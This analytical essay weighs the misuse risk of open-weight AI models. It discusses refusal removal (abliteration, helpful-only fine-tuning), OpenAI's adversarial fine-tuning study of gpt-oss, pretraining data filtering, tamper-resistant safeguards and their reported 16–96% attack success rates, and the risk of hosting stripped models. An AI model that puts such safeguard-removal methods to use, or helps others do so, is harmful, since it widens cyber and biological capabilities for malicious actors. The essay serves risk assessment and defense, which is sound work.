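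Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's "lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", but their own experiment suggests that the larger increase came from publishing the weights of a model that could write such exploits. If Z.ai had trained the model to refuse far more often, the refusals might have kept out some careless or unskilled users for a short time, but one person could probably still have removed them for a few thousand dollars and shared the result.

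### Measuring the risk before release

Anthropic published its results a month after the weights came out, when they could no longer affect the decision. OpenAI ran a more timely test in 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They tried to do what a skilled attacker with plenty of resources might do to the model after its release:

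1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which gave them a helpful-only version.
2. They trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it relevant tasks and a web browser. For computer security, they used hacking-competition challenges.
3. They compared the results with those of closed models and of other open-weight models.

The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk in both fields. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with open-weight models, but it was not substantially more capable than the best of them. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

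This is a good way to estimate marginal risk because it measures what attackers could make of the model and subtracts what they already had. It is also better than testing an abliterated copy alone, which shows what the model can already do but not what further training could add. Adam Hadley seems to have overlooked this study when he said in July 2026 that no major open-weight developer had published a test without refusals. The study goes further than the test he asked for.

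The method has limits. OpenAI chose the tests and judged its own product. An attacker may think of an improvement that OpenAI didn't, or combine the model with tools that don't exist yet. The comparison also depends on what else is public. If every developer shows that its model is only 5% more dangerous than the last one, ten releases raise the danger by 63% (1.05 to the tenth power), although each looked harmless. A developer should therefore also compare the model with a fixed threshold, as OpenAI did.

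Later practice has been uneven. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai made progress with GLM-5.3 by publishing cyber scores, delaying the weights and giving partners early access. But Baptista and Chen's account of the plan mentions no test of a version without refusals, and attackers had such a version within days.

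### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, but a developer could keep that knowledge out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats.

The filtered models did much worse on tests of the subject and as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted further training meant to add the missing knowledge, even with 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, which developers apply after a model has learned the material. Removing such a model's refusals would make it respond to questions on the subject but wouldn't add the missing knowledge.

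Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*. But it removed many harmless documents too, and they list several other limits:

- Wallace and colleagues found that one version of filtering did not work for gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is difficult to tell why the results differ.
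- Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics, or for tendencies such as rudeness and compliance with harmful requests.
- It isn't clear whether filtering can separate skills that are closely related, such as attacking and defending computers.

*Deep Ignorance* also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for instance through a search tool. Filtering would probably still hinder a novice more than an expert, because a novice may not know what to look for.

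Filtering would have been a poor remedy for GLM-5.3. The model's hacking ability depends on its programming skill, which is what most of its users want, and Z.ai built much of that ability through training after pretraining. Filtering is better suited to biology, where a developer can leave out much specialist knowledge and still sell a useful assistant. It would help most if all the leading open-weight developers did it, because if one of them publishes an equally capable model with the knowledge left in, attackers will use that one.

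Evaluators would also lose a source of training data for safeguards, because a helpful-only model without the knowledge can't produce accurate harmful examples in that field. A laboratory might therefore need to keep a second, unfiltered model in-house.

### Making refusals harder to remove

Developers can also train a model so that its refusals survive tampering. One method simulates attempts to retrain the model and rewards it for still refusing afterwards. Another links the model's harmful and useful abilities, so that training it on harmful material also makes it worse at everything else.

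In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested both methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that simple attacks still succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time. They propose adding abliteration to the training, which lowered the success of some attacks by 10% to 20%. The existing methods also tended to make models worse at following harmless instructions.

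A reduction of that size would help in a hosted model, where each attacker has to get past the safeguards separately. It would help less in a model that people download, because once one attempt succeeds, everyone can use the result. Suppose any one group has only a 10% chance of defeating a defence. If 50 groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5% (1 − 0.9^50). In practice their attempts wouldn't be independent, since a strength or flaw in the defence could make them all fail or all succeed.

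Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and think tamper resistance can only make removing them more work. This might still be useful. If removing a new model's safeguards took three months instead of three days, the group in the first illustration would prevent 90d by withholding its copy, and defenders would have that time to prepare. Results on small models give little reason to expect such a long delay soon.

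### If the capability already exists

Withholding another copy of a small model that already has dozens of stripped versions is mostly futile, because attackers can get the same thing elsewhere. People who publish or host stripped models often make this argument against restraint in general, but it holds only if everyone who would misuse the capability can already reach it.

The largest models are an exception. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that running a stripped GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. A hosting company supplies that power.

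Suppose 100 people with harmful aims have the equipment and skill to run a stripped model themselves, and a hosted version brings in 900 more. The newcomers are less skilled, so each does a tenth as much damage as one of the original 100. Hosting then raises the total damage by 90%, even though the weights were already public. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Cisco Talos's logs support the assumption that less skilled attackers achieve less, and some criminals pay for services like Luciferus, which shows that they value convenience.

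Price matters for the same reason. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as competing closed models. In AISI's tests, a full attempt on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker who can rent a stripped model can afford many failed attempts.

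A host can also close its service if the damage turns out worse than expected. Other companies might then offer the same model, but some customers who had found the first service through a web search wouldn't bother to look for another.
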